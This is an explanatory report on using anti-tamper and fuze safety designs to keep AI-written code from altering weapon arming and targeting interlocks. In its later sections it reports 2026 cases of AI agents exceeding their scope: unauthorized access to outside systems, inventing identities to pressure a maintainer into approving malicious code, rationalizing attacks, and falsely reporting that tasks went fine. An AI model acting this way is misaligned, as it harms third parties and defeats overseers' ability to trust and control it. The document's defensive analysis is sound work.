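# Using anti-tamper techniques to keep AI-written software from changing weapon safety interlocks

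## Weapon interlocks, anti-tamper protection and software written by AI

A weapon interlock is a device or check that blocks a dangerous action, such as detonating a warhead, until set conditions hold. Anti-tamper engineering, a separate field, makes it harder for a foreign power that captures or buys a weapon to take it apart, learn how it works or modify it. Interlock designers have mostly worried about accidents, and anti-tamper engineers about foreign laboratories. AI that writes software gives both groups a problem, because code that no engineer wrote line by line can now end up in the same weapon as the interlock with the manufacturer's approval.

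### Arming constraints and targeting constraints

Everyday devices have interlocks, such as the switches in a microwave oven's door latch. When someone opens the door, the switches cut power to the part that makes the microwaves. The oven's power has to pass through these switches, so it cannot heat without them. They also block heating by default, so nobody has to notice the open door and turn the oven off.

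Weapon interlocks work the same way, with higher stakes, and enforce two kinds of conditions. An arming constraint must hold before a warhead or gun can fire. A targeting constraint limits where, when or against what a crew or onboard computer may use the weapon.

An imaginary loitering munition can serve as an example. It is a small propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead in its nose, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives on it. A crew launches it from a tube on a truck. Its main onboard computer, called the mission computer, runs the navigation, the camera and an AI model that recognizes vehicles, and the manufacturer updates the computer's software every few weeks. The munition's arming constraint keeps the warhead inert until the munition has left the tube and flown a safe distance from the crew. Its targeting constraints allow it to attack only military vehicles,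 only inside a box that the crew drew on a map, and only during the next forty minutes.

The arming constraint depends on simple physical facts and stays the same for the life of the weapon, so an engineer can reasonably hope to fix it permanently at the factory. The map box changes with every mission, so somebody has to be able to write it. The "only military vehicles" constraint is harder still, because no simple sensor detects military vehicles. The munition must rely on the AI model's classification, and the manufacturer keeps changing the model.

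### Firmware and digital signatures

A designer can build an interlock from springs, switches and fixed circuits, or write it as a program. The program is usually firmware, which is software stored in a device to start it and run its basic functions. Firmware stays in a memory chip when the power is off, and the manufacturer can usually replace it with a newer version. The update route that lets in a bug fix will also let in other changes to the interlock unless something checks them.

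The usual check is a digital signature. The manufacturer runs the update through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The manufacturer then combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the signing key. In the textbook version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the signature is s = h^d mod n, where h is the fingerprint, d is the signing key, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by a large public number n. Real products add further safeguards. The weapon holds n and another public number, e. When an update arrives, the weapon computes the fingerprint afresh and checks that it equals s^e mod n. If someone has altered even a single bit of the file, the two numbers differ and the weapon rejects the update. Without d, nobody has a practical way to produce a new signature that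 passes. The program that does the checking must itself be trustworthy, so designers like to start from a hardware root of trust, a chip that the rest of the system trusts without further checks.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key approved this exact file, but not who or what wrote it or whether it is safe. If a coding assistant deletes the line that keeps the munition inside its map box, and the manufacturer signs the result along with four hundred other changes, every munition in the field will accept it.

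### What anti-tamper policy protects

The Department of Defense sets US anti-tamper policy in Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). The department amended the directive for the third time in December 2020 to move responsibility for it to the research and engineering office. The glossary defines anti-tamper as systems engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of "critical program information" in US defense systems, including exported versions. The aim is to impede the development of countermeasures, unintended technology transfer, and "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering."

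The directive takes its definition of critical program information from a separate instruction, 5200.39. Roughly, the term means the parts of a design that give US forces their technical advantage. A program weighs how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be to foreign access, then chooses protection in proportion, "when warranted." It writes a plan that lists the critical information, the protections, the way to evaluate them and the handling of cryptographic keys. People from outside the program then evaluate the result. Before an export, the Department of Defense's policy office has to ensure that the system meets its anti-tamper requirements. One of the department's two stated policies is that anti-tamper should support arms sales while preserving US and foreign investments in critical program information.

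The definition therefore covers alteration, which matters to anyone hoping to use anti-tamper rules to protect interlocks, but only as a harm that results when someone exploits secrets. The rule that a warhead must stay inert near its own crew is not a secret, and engineers publish the general requirements for such devices in open standards. A weapon whose only sensitive feature was its interlock might have no critical program information for an anti-tamper plan to cover. The phrase "due to reverse engineering" limits the definition further, because a coding assistant at the munition's manufacturer already has the source code and does not need to work backwards from the hardware, as a foreign laboratory would, to find out what to change.

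Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping a design secret, from integrity, which means keeping its behavior unchanged. A system can have either without the other. A mechanical lock can be nearly impossible to alter through software even if its drawings are public. Encrypted firmware can be unreadable to foreign intelligence services while the manufacturer's own staff rewrite it every week.

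The goals also call for different engineering in at least two respects. First, delaying a rival is often enough to protect a secret, because the US may have moved on to a newer design by the time the rival works out the old one, whereas an interlock has to keep working for as long as the weapon contains explosive. Second, a device that detects tampering can sensibly protect a secret by erasing it, but erasing the firmware that keeps a warhead inert is sensible only if the warhead cannot fire without it.

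Anti-tamper policy had a different purpose from protecting interlocks, but many of the same parts serve both goals. A sealed enclosure, a signature check or a write-protected memory chip makes a design harder to read, harder to change, or both. It is therefore worth finding out how well anti-tamper tools can keep AI-written software from changing interlocks.

### Anti-tamper in the policy on autonomous weapons

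The Pentagon has asked for anti-tamper measures on autonomous weapons since 2012, for a stated purpose much closer to what an interlock needs. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons with autonomous functions, including those, like the imaginary munition, that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is the first version of the directive, and *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it.

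Under the key clause in both versions, designers are to give hardware and software "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms, along with safety and computer security measures, in keeping with the possible consequences of two events. One is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The wording for the other event changed between versions, as did several nearby provisions that are relevant to interlocks.

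| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The other event in the anti-tamper clause | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| What the design must guard against at senior review | Failures that could lead to unintended engagements "or to loss of control of the system" | Failures, with no mention of loss of control |
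| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that fits the commander's and operator's intentions | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not go on to engage targets that no operator selected | No separate rule |
| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must show that developers can reprogram the system quickly |

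Both versions of the clause mention unauthorized parties. The 2023 wording is wider in one way, since someone can interfere with a munition (by shifting its map box, for example) without taking control of it. It is narrower in another way, because the 2023 text drops the phrase "loss of control of the system". In the 2012 enclosures, which set out the tests and reviews, that phrase mostly appears with no party named. On an ordinary reading, it covers a munition that stops responding to its crew because of its own software.

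The significance of this change is debatable. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change" when it was released and said one aim was to clarify the language. Some of what was lost also appears elsewhere in the 2023 text. It incorporates a set of AI principles, one of which is that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. Its definition of "failure" includes software coding errors and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. However, the glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It is unclear whether a bad update that took away the crew's ability to call the munition back would count as a failure that reviewers must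 minimize if the munition still hit a legitimate target.

The clause has some force. Three senior officials must check anti-tamper protection, among other things, before an autonomous weapon like the imaginary munition enters formal development, and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not cover the design clause itself. However, the word "appropriate" sets no specific level of protection, so a program could satisfy the clause without showing that software cannot change its arming constraint.

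The 2023 text of 3000.09 also does not list the anti-tamper directive, 5200.47E, among its references. It ties its anti-tamper requirement to a computer security instruction, Military Standard 882E on system safety and a general instruction on protecting technology. An engineer who looks in 5200.47E for a definition of the "anti-tamper mechanisms" in 3000.09 will find one about critical program information, which does not quite fit the purpose the mechanisms serve in 3000.09.

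### Whether a developer's own AI is an "unauthorized party"

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the clause mentions AI as a possible source of interference, and the 2023 glossary does not define "unauthorized party." Whether the clause covers interference by AI therefore depends on how one reads that term.

The natural reading of "unauthorized party" excludes the developer's AI. A party is a person or an organization, and a coding assistant is a tool used by an authorized party. The manufacturer chose the assistant, gave it access to the code and signed the result. If an engineer had deleted the map-box check by mistake, nobody would call that interference by an unauthorized party.

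The case for including it starts from the scope of the permission. Authority to do one job does not cover other jobs. A technician cleared to replace a munition's battery who also adjusts its fuze has done something unauthorized. Likewise, an AI agent assigned to improve navigation has no authority to change the arming constraint, even though it is allowed to work on the software. This argument seems right, but it helps only if someone wrote down the limits of the task beforehand. A manufacturer that tells an agent to "fix the failing tests" across the whole code base has given it permission to change nearly anything. If the manufacturer then reviews and signs the change, it has arguably authorized it after the fact, whether or not the reviewer understood it.

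The anti-tamper clause probably does not cover changes made by the developer's own AI in the usual case, but other parts of the directive do, since they apply whoever made the change. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires further changes to go through appropriate testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded." A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. These rules depend on people noticing the change. Deleting one line of code can greatly change what the munition can do, but the duty to seek a new review begins only once somebody has seen the difference.

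The rule on reprogramming can conflict with keeping an interlock fixed. Before a system is fielded, the senior officials must verify that tests have shown that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The rule is reasonable, since a weapon with a known fault and no quick fix is also dangerous. But if a weapon program meets it by making all of its software easy to replace, any interlock in that software becomes easy to replace too. To meet the rule and keep the interlock fixed, the program has to keep the interlock separate from the software that developers can reprogram.

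### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that.

As of early October there is no public sign that the update has come out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still described it as pending on 24 July, but that was before the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without making it public. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of the policy as the latest. As far as outsiders can tell, that version is still current, including its anti-tamper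 clause.

There are reasons to expect the clause to survive. The memorandum requires the update to be consistent with the memorandum's policy section, which says that no "commercial entity or adversary" may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. A clause against interference by unauthorized parties is consistent with that policy. The memorandum goes further than 3000.09 in one respect, because "commercial entity" includes the weapon's own manufacturer and the company that supplies its AI. It would not settle the case of the coding assistant, though, because a government office could approve an update without realizing that an AI had removed a safety check. The government would then have given its approval but arguably lacked the knowledge.

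The same sentence in the memorandum also bars companies from being able to "prevent use of" a military AI system, which is a problem for some interlock designs because an interlock is a means of preventing use. If only the manufacturer could change the munition's constraints, it could also stop the munition from firing. An interlock that complies with the memorandum would probably have to be under government control.

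The larger worry is what else a hurried revision might change. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. Testing matters most here because the directive relies heavily on it to catch a damaged interlock. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes a broader revision that would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and assigns them to drones. If such software drew the munition's map box instead of the crew, an onboard interlock could enforce the box perfectly and still let the munition go to the wrong place.

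### How AI-written code reaches a weapon

AI-written code enters military software the same way as any other code. A developer asks a coding assistant for a function, a correction or a test, and the result goes into the project's code base. After review and testing, the manufacturer builds it into an update, signs it and sends it to the field. The Pentagon now treats this as normal practice. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that an instruction titled "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction calls AI assistance "a significant force multiplier," classes AI-generated code as unverified input, and requires human approval of AI changes to safety-critical functions. It covers code, scripts and automated tests. An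 assistant that writes both a change and its test can make the same mistake in both. MeriTalk gives no figure for how much military code AI now writes, or how much of it goes into weapons. A manufacturer can also change the munition's software without new code, by retraining its vehicle-recognition model and shipping new weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior.

An AI-originated change is any change to code, settings, data or model weights that an AI wrote, altered or installed. Such a change may be careless or, conceivably, deliberate, and it may reach the munition with a valid signature and every required approval. Can anti-tamper techniques make it impossible for that change, or any other software, to alter the munition's arming and targeting constraints?

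## Deciding which rules must not change, and who might change them

Before an engineer can lock an interlock, somebody has to write down which rules it enforces and which parts of each rule must stay the same. A second imaginary weapon, with a shorter and more exact list of rules than the loitering munition, makes this easier to work through. It is an interceptor drone, a fast quadcopter with a small warhead. A crew keeps it in a launch box beside an airbase and sends it up to destroy attack drones. Its mission computer flies it, processes the camera's images and runs an AI model that recognizes targets. The manufacturer updates that software every three weeks. The interceptor has four rules, with invented numbers:

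1. It cannot arm until it has sensed its own launch and flown 150 meters from the launch box.
2. It cannot arm unless a human operator's consent signal has reached it within the last ten seconds.
3. It cannot arm outside a fenced area, which the crew marks on a map.
4. It may engage drones but never people.

Rules 1 and 2 are arming constraints and rule 4 is a targeting constraint. Rule 3 is both, because it limits where the crew may use the weapon by keeping the warhead inert. All four rules only block actions, so loosening one could kill the crew or a bystander, while tightening one could leave the airbase undefended, which might help an enemy just as much. Interlocks protect against the first kind of harm. Making them unchangeable also helps prevent the second, but only as a side effect.

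### Logic, settings and inputs

Each rule has three parts that software could change. The logic is the comparison, such as "if the distance is below the minimum, keep the warhead inert." The settings are the values in the comparison, such as a minimum of 150 meters. The inputs are the measurements it uses, such as the distance flown so far. Changing any one of these can defeat the rule, even if the other two stay the same. If the minimum becomes 1.5 meters, or the distance reading is wrong, the drone can arm next to its crew even though the logic is correct.

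Rule 1 is the easiest to make permanent. Like the munition's arming constraint, it can stay the same for the life of the weapon, and a sensor can detect its inputs without the mission computer. Rule 2's logic is equally stable, but its input is a radio message. If the mission computer receives the message and passes on only a yes or no, any software on that computer can produce a yes without anyone pressing the button.

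The fence in rule 3, like the munition's map box, is a setting that the crew must be able to change. Its input, the drone's position, normally comes from the same mission computer that runs the AI. Rule 4 hardly has separate parts. Like the munition's vehicle constraint, it is not contained in any single line of code and depends on a recognition model that the manufacturer keeps changing.

A part of a rule belongs on the unchangeable list if the designers know its correct value at the factory, expect that value to hold for as long as the drone is in service, and believe a wrong value could get someone killed. By that test, the list should include the logic of rules 1, 2 and 3 and the settings of rules 1 and 2. The fence has to stay off the list, but the requirement to always have one can go on it. Rule 4 fails the test as it stands, because nobody knows the correct weights at the factory.

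A software update can't change a rule on the list. If the manufacturer later fits a larger warhead and 150 meters is no longer far enough, technicians have to bring in every interceptor and change a part. This is a good reason to keep the list short and to be skeptical of any program that would make every rule permanent because that sounds safest.

It is also a good reason to write the test down before arguing about particular parts. In a 2004 review of anti-tamper protection, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that program managers struggled to decide which technologies were critical enough to protect, because the definition was subjective and different people could reach different conclusions. Other organizations could check a manager's assessment, but none had complete information across all programs. An interlock team has an easier job because "could this kill the crew?"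 is a clearer question than "is this technology critical?", but two engineers could still disagree about whether ten seconds is a fixed value or a preference.

### How an AI could change a rule

An AI could write a change inside the manufacturer's development process, break into the server that distributes updates, or run on the interceptor's mission computer. It could also alter the settings, maps or model weights that the software reads, or persuade a person to approve a change. These routes need different amounts of access, and some require no bad intent.

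The development process is the most ordinary route and probably the most likely. In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, Lavelle (2025), a Navy officer who builds software for aircrews, described how an aviator asked him for a flight-planning tool at 9:04 one morning and had it by 12:40 that afternoon. No human wrote any of its more than 5,000 lines of code. Lavelle advised the military to start with software that is not safety-critical. He also expected later models to do in days work that now takes years, including writing software for autonomous drones and reworking safety-critical systems.

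The Pentagon's instruction of September 2026 already allows AI changes to safety-critical functions if a human approves them. According to MeriTalk, it also leaves developers fully accountable for AI-generated code and requires them to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The record will help investigators trace a bad change afterwards. The approval rule works only if someone recognizes that a function is safety-critical. An assistant that tidies up the interceptor's navigation code could alter the distance estimate that rule 1 relies on without touching any file that mentions the warhead.

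Even careful reviewers miss things, and the misses add up. Suppose that each update contains 400 AI-written changes, that one change in 10,000 would loosen a rule, and that reviewers and tests together catch 95 percent of those. With seventeen updates a year, or 6,800 changes, an average of 0.034 rule-loosening changes would get through each year, and 0.68 over twenty years in service. The chance of at least one getting through is 1 − e^(−0.68), or about 49 percent. If reviewers and tests catch 99 percent, the chance falls to about 13 percent. These figures are made up and treat each change as independent, but they show why a good review process is a weak substitute for a rule that no update can change. Lavelle's experience suggests that AI-written code also needs more tests. He wrote thirty end-to-end tests for his AI-built application, but thought five would have been enough if he had coded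 it himself.

Breaking into an update server takes much more skill, and the AI would be acting without permission. Models are getting better at this kind of task. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. AISI had spent five months preparing the test. The simulated company had no security staff, whereas a weapons manufacturer should have some. Controlling the server would also not be enough if the interceptor accepts only updates with a valid signature and the signing key is kept elsewhere.

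AI on the mission computer is already inside the weapon, so it doesn't need to break into a server. What it could change depends on the kind of AI. The interceptor's recognition model takes an image and outputs a label with a confidence score. It can break rule 4 by mislabeling a person as a drone, but it can't rewrite the code for rule 1. If an AI agent that plans missions and runs its own commands shares a computer with the interlock's code, only that computer's permissions keep it from changing the code.

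Outsiders know little about how closely the Pentagon watches such systems. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. The projects included systems for identifying battlefield targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty, and ten is a small sample of the more than 300 the Pentagon has under way.

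Settings, maps and weights are easy to overlook because they do not look like software. MeriTalk's account of the Pentagon instruction lists code, scripts and automated tests among the things that need rigorous review. A file of fence coordinates and a retrained recognition model are none of these, but either could change what the interceptor attacks. A reviewer also cannot read millions of weights and spot the one that matters. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, described a related problem in office computing to ITPro for *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. He said an agent sometimes changes a configuration that nobody meant it to change, and in some cases then reports that the task went fine.

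Persuasion targets the people who approve changes, and it does not require lying. A reviewer with 400 changes to review will read the assistant's summaries, and one like "simplifies the position check" may be true but omit the part that matters. An agent could also deceive people on purpose, which until recently was mostly a theoretical concern.

### Agents outside their permitted scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models went beyond the boundaries of an internal test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1604*). In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during misconfigured tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity evaluation, also in July, in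 which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. None of these incidents involved a weapon interlock.

These incidents are also poor evidence of how often a coding assistant at a weapons manufacturer would do something similar. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber behavior, and it found no resulting real-world harm. An OpenAI model took two of the 19 actions, and OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went beyond its scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment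 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Beyond its own four cases, Anthropic found none of similar or worse severity in a search of about 481 million transcripts. That suggests such behavior is rare outside unusual tests, although the search could catch only what its filters were designed to detect.

The incidents are more useful as evidence of which safeguards held. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A reviewer at the interceptor's manufacturer would have to be as vigilant as the maintainer who refused the code, every three weeks for twenty years.

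Better instructions would help, but probably not enough. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models. An agent's correct answer to "are you allowed to change the arming code?" is therefore weak evidence that it will leave the code alone.

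In October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices on "control incidents", their name for this kind of event. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, with no operator or adversary directing them. The category is useful to investigators, who need to know whether to look for a hacker, but the interceptor's designer can mostly ignore it. A fixed minimum distance should hold whether an attempt to change it comes from a careless assistant, an agent pursuing its task too hard or a foreign intelligence service using an AI as a tool, and the design should not depend on telling these apart.

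### The attacker that anti-tamper engineers planned for

Anti-tamper engineers started with a different opponent in mind, someone who has the weapon on a workbench. The Pentagon set up its anti-tamper policy in 1999 to protect US technologies from exploitation. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* traces the reasoning to an older security manual, which called for countermeasures against foreign intelligence collection. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-tamper technologies seek to keep critical military systems data* (2010) describes an office working to slow the spread of US military technologies among terrorists and potential national adversaries.

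That attacker has physical access to the hardware. A foreign laboratory that recovers a crashed interceptor can cut open the case, probe the circuit board, and ruin several drones while learning how to open the next one, and it may have years to do so. Software, by contrast, can act only through the electrical connections that the designer provided. If none leads from the mission computer to the part that enforces rule 1, a better AI model cannot create one.

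In other respects, a coding assistant at the manufacturer is in a stronger position than the laboratory. It already has the source code, and often the tests and design documents. It gets a new opportunity with each update, and one bad update can affect every interceptor in the field. The laboratory has to get hold of a drone first, and its alterations affect only that drone.

The two can work together. Suppose the manufacturer had approved updates with a secret code that every interceptor also stored and used to check them. A laboratory that extracted the secret from one captured drone could then make updates that all the others would accept. With the signature scheme described earlier, each drone holds only public numbers, so extracting them would not let the laboratory forge updates. Designers who choose a shared secret anyway need strong physical protection for every drone, because extracting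 the secret from the least protected one would endanger the whole fleet.

### What the published techniques do against software

Only the broad categories of anti-tamper technique are public, since the Department of Defense has the Air Force maintain classification guidance for the field. GAO gives software encryption and protective coatings as examples, and *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques* adds systems that deny access to hardware. *SR-9 Tamper Resistance and Detection*, a control in NIST's security catalogue, covers obfuscation and self-checking, which make reverse engineering and modification harder, slower and more expensive. Secure boot and write protection are common in civilian electronics too.

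The table rates each technique against an attacker who can change the interceptor only through software, by any of the five routes.

| Technique | What it does | Help against software alone | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Makes stored firmware unreadable without a key | Little | The drone decrypts its firmware in order to run it, and an AI at the manufacturer works on the code before anyone encrypts it. |
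| Obfuscation | Rearranges a program so that people struggle to follow it | Little | It slows an intruder who has only the finished program. A coding assistant works on the clear version. |
| Coatings and tamper sensors | Resist or detect drilling, probing and opening the case | None directly | An update comes in through a data connection and leaves the case shut. |
| Key erasure | Wipes secret keys when the device detects tampering | Little | A software change trips no physical sensor. |
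| Secure boot | Uses a hardware root of trust to check the signature on firmware before it runs | Partial | It stops unsigned code but accepts a harmful change that has a valid signature. |
| Write protection | Physically or electrically stops anyone from overwriting stored firmware | Strong for what it covers | The firmware stays the same whoever wrote or approved the change, provided that software cannot switch the protection off. |

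Encryption and obfuscation get low ratings because they protect secrets, and in the most likely route the AI already knows those secrets. Obfuscation may even do harm if reviewers have to confirm that the interlock's finished program matches its design, because they need that program to be as readable as possible. Self-checking, in which a program compares its own fingerprint with a stored one, does address alteration, but an update that replaces the program can usually replace the stored fingerprint too.

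Coatings and sensors cannot stop a bad update, but they can stop someone with a soldering iron from removing the write protection that does. A designer could also set the interceptor to erase its keys whenever a firmware check fails. This would catch some software attacks, but it would also let anyone who can send the drone a bad file disable it, including an enemy whose attack drones are on the way. Rejecting the file and keeping the old firmware is usually better.

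Secure boot protects well against an intruder who controls the update server but not the signing key. Because it runs when the drone starts up, it gives little protection against an agent that later alters the running program in memory. It covers maps and weights only if the designers included them in the signed package, which is hard to do for a geofence that a crew redraws in the field.

Write protection is the only technique in the table that has the same result for every route, because it does not depend on who asked for the change or how convincing their reasons were. It protects a rule's logic and fixed settings, but not its inputs. For example, if the code for rule 2 sits in a chip that nobody can overwrite, but the mission computer tells that chip whether the operator has consented, an AI on the mission computer could arm the warhead by sending a false yes. Rule 1 is the best place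 to begin, since its inputs are physical events that need not pass through the mission computer.

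## Building arming conditions from parts that run no software

Rule 1 keeps the interceptor's warhead unarmed until the drone has sensed its own launch and flown 150 meters from its box. Fuze engineers have enforced rules like this since the Second World War, and for most of that time they did it without software. A fuze controls when a munition's main charge goes off. According to *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994), it keeps the munition safe in storage, handling and launch, arms it after sensing the conditions of actual use, and fires it at the right moment. Rule 1 covers only the first two functions.

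### The safe-and-arm device

The safe-and-arm device is the part of a fuze that enforces arming constraints. A warhead's main explosive is usually hard to set off, so the fuze uses a sequence of charges called the explosive train. A tiny amount of sensitive explosive sets off a larger, less sensitive charge, which sets off the warhead. In the traditional design, a solid barrier interrupts the train and stops the blast if the sensitive explosive goes off by accident.

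Two locks hold the barrier in place, and each opens in response to a different physical event. In an artillery shell, for example, the violent acceleration of firing opens one lock, and the spin from the grooves in the gun barrel opens the other. Dropping the shell off a truck might imitate the acceleration, but not the spin. No software controls the barrier, so changing software cannot move it early.

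Newer electronic fuzes have no barrier. They use only explosives that need a strong, sudden pulse of electricity, and switches block the energy for that pulse until launch. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), by the chief of the Army's fuze management office, describes the rules planned for these designs. At least two safety features must control at least three breaks in the energy path. At least one break must be "dynamic", which in practice means a switch that passes energy only while it keeps turning on and off, so no energy gets through if it jams in either position. These fuzes do contain logic chips, which need separate rules.

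The standard also defines "armed" cautiously. A fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the barrier would let 0.5 percent of accidental blasts through, at a 95 percent confidence level (Lalbahadur, 2018, *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*). A fuze whose barrier stopped 99 blasts out of 100 would therefore count as armed.

### What the fuze standards require

The main US standard is the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1316F, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017). It is still current, although work on a revision G had started by August 2026 (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*). The current version of its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187, dates from June 2022. The two are closely related because the US working group that writes MIL-STD-1316 also co-chairs the NATO team responsible for fuzes.

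*Proving Fuze Safety*, an Army briefing (Redington, 2024), explains that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and that warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. Experience with such accidents led designers in the Second World War to first require two independent "environments", meaning physical conditions such as acceleration or spin that the fuze can sense.

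The standard also sets limits on how often the safety system may fail. Redington gives these for launched munitions:

| Phase | Fuze arms when it should not | Warhead goes off when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After launch, before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After leaving the tube, before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

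The limits are strictest before launch, when people may be handling the munition or sleeping near it. A weapon program has to support its figures with a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of failures that could lead to an accident. Review boards then examine the design. Redington notes that each board needs intimate knowledge of how the fuze works, with "no secret sauce", which is another reason not to obfuscate an interlock's program.

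Janow listed two rules for the new revision. The most important for software is that the fuze must be able to arm only as a result of sensing the physical conditions of launch or flight. The other is that the control of its safety features must be isolated from everything else in the munition. Any component that a designer cannot isolate, including software, counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the fuze standard.

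So if the interceptor's mission computer signals to the fuze that the drone has launched, the computer's software becomes fuze software, and the manufacturer would have to justify an update to a fuze safety board every three weeks. Giving the fuze its own sensors would be much easier. Lalbahadur's quiz includes a similar case, in which a missile's guidance processor confirms to the fuze that it has sensed launch acceleration. In the quiz, this is not a valid arming environment, and one of the possible answers for why is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

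### Rule 1 in the interceptor

A quadcopter is harder to protect this way than a shell because it takes off gently, and a soldier lifting it out of its box could produce much the same motion. One solution is to have the box throw the drone out with a powerful spring, so that a lock in the fuze opens only after a push of that strength and duration.

Distance is harder to measure. A shell leaves the gun at a known speed, so a timer can stand in for distance, but a quadcopter can hover, and a timer could run out while it is still above the crew. Measuring the air that flows past the drone seems better in still air, but wind would also count as distance traveled. In a wind of 10 meters per second, 150 meters of air passes a hovering drone in fifteen seconds.

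The designer could count only the time the drone spends at an airspeed above 25 meters per second, and forbid launches in winds above 10 meters per second. The drone would then cover at least 15 meters of ground every second, or 150 meters in ten seconds, but it could do so while circling the crew. A pressure sensor would solve this problem, because air pressure falls by almost 2 percent over a climb of 150 meters, and a drone 150 meters above its box is at least 150 meters from it. However, every interceptor would have to climb before it could arm, which takes several seconds that the airbase may not have.

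These designs are invented, and a real one would need testing against gusts, dropped boxes and blocked sensors. The designer often has to replace the rule on paper with a slightly different one that a simple sensor can check. For example, "has climbed 150 meters since launch" is stricter than "is 150 meters away", but no software update can change it.

Drones are also putting pressure on the standards. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new guidance, JOTP-057, on fuzes that operators control remotely, meant to help developers build safe and recoverable systems for armed drones. They also cite a July 2025 memo that gives weapons boards thirty days to respond to requests to arm small drones. That may be enough time to review a copy of a proven design, but it is short for a new one.

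### Programmable chips in safety features

Many modern fuzes use logic chips instead of springs. In *Use of PLD's in Fuze Safety Critical Circuits*, Hubal, a fuze designer who was also a member of the Army's fuze safety board, called programmable chips essential because they let fuzes measure their surroundings and time events precisely. The Department of Defense's guidance on these chips is its *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), known as JOTP-051. Its requirements are the same as those in a March 2011 manual, which Hughes, a Navy engineer, summarized for industry that May in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*.

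The central rule is that a chip in a safety feature "shall not be re-programmable". Devices whose logic is fixed in their physical structure are preferable. An earlier, stricter version barred erasable memory and allowed a programmable chip only if nobody could change its logic, "intentionally or inadvertently", after the factory programmed it (Hughes (2007), in *Technical Manual for the use of Logic Devices*).

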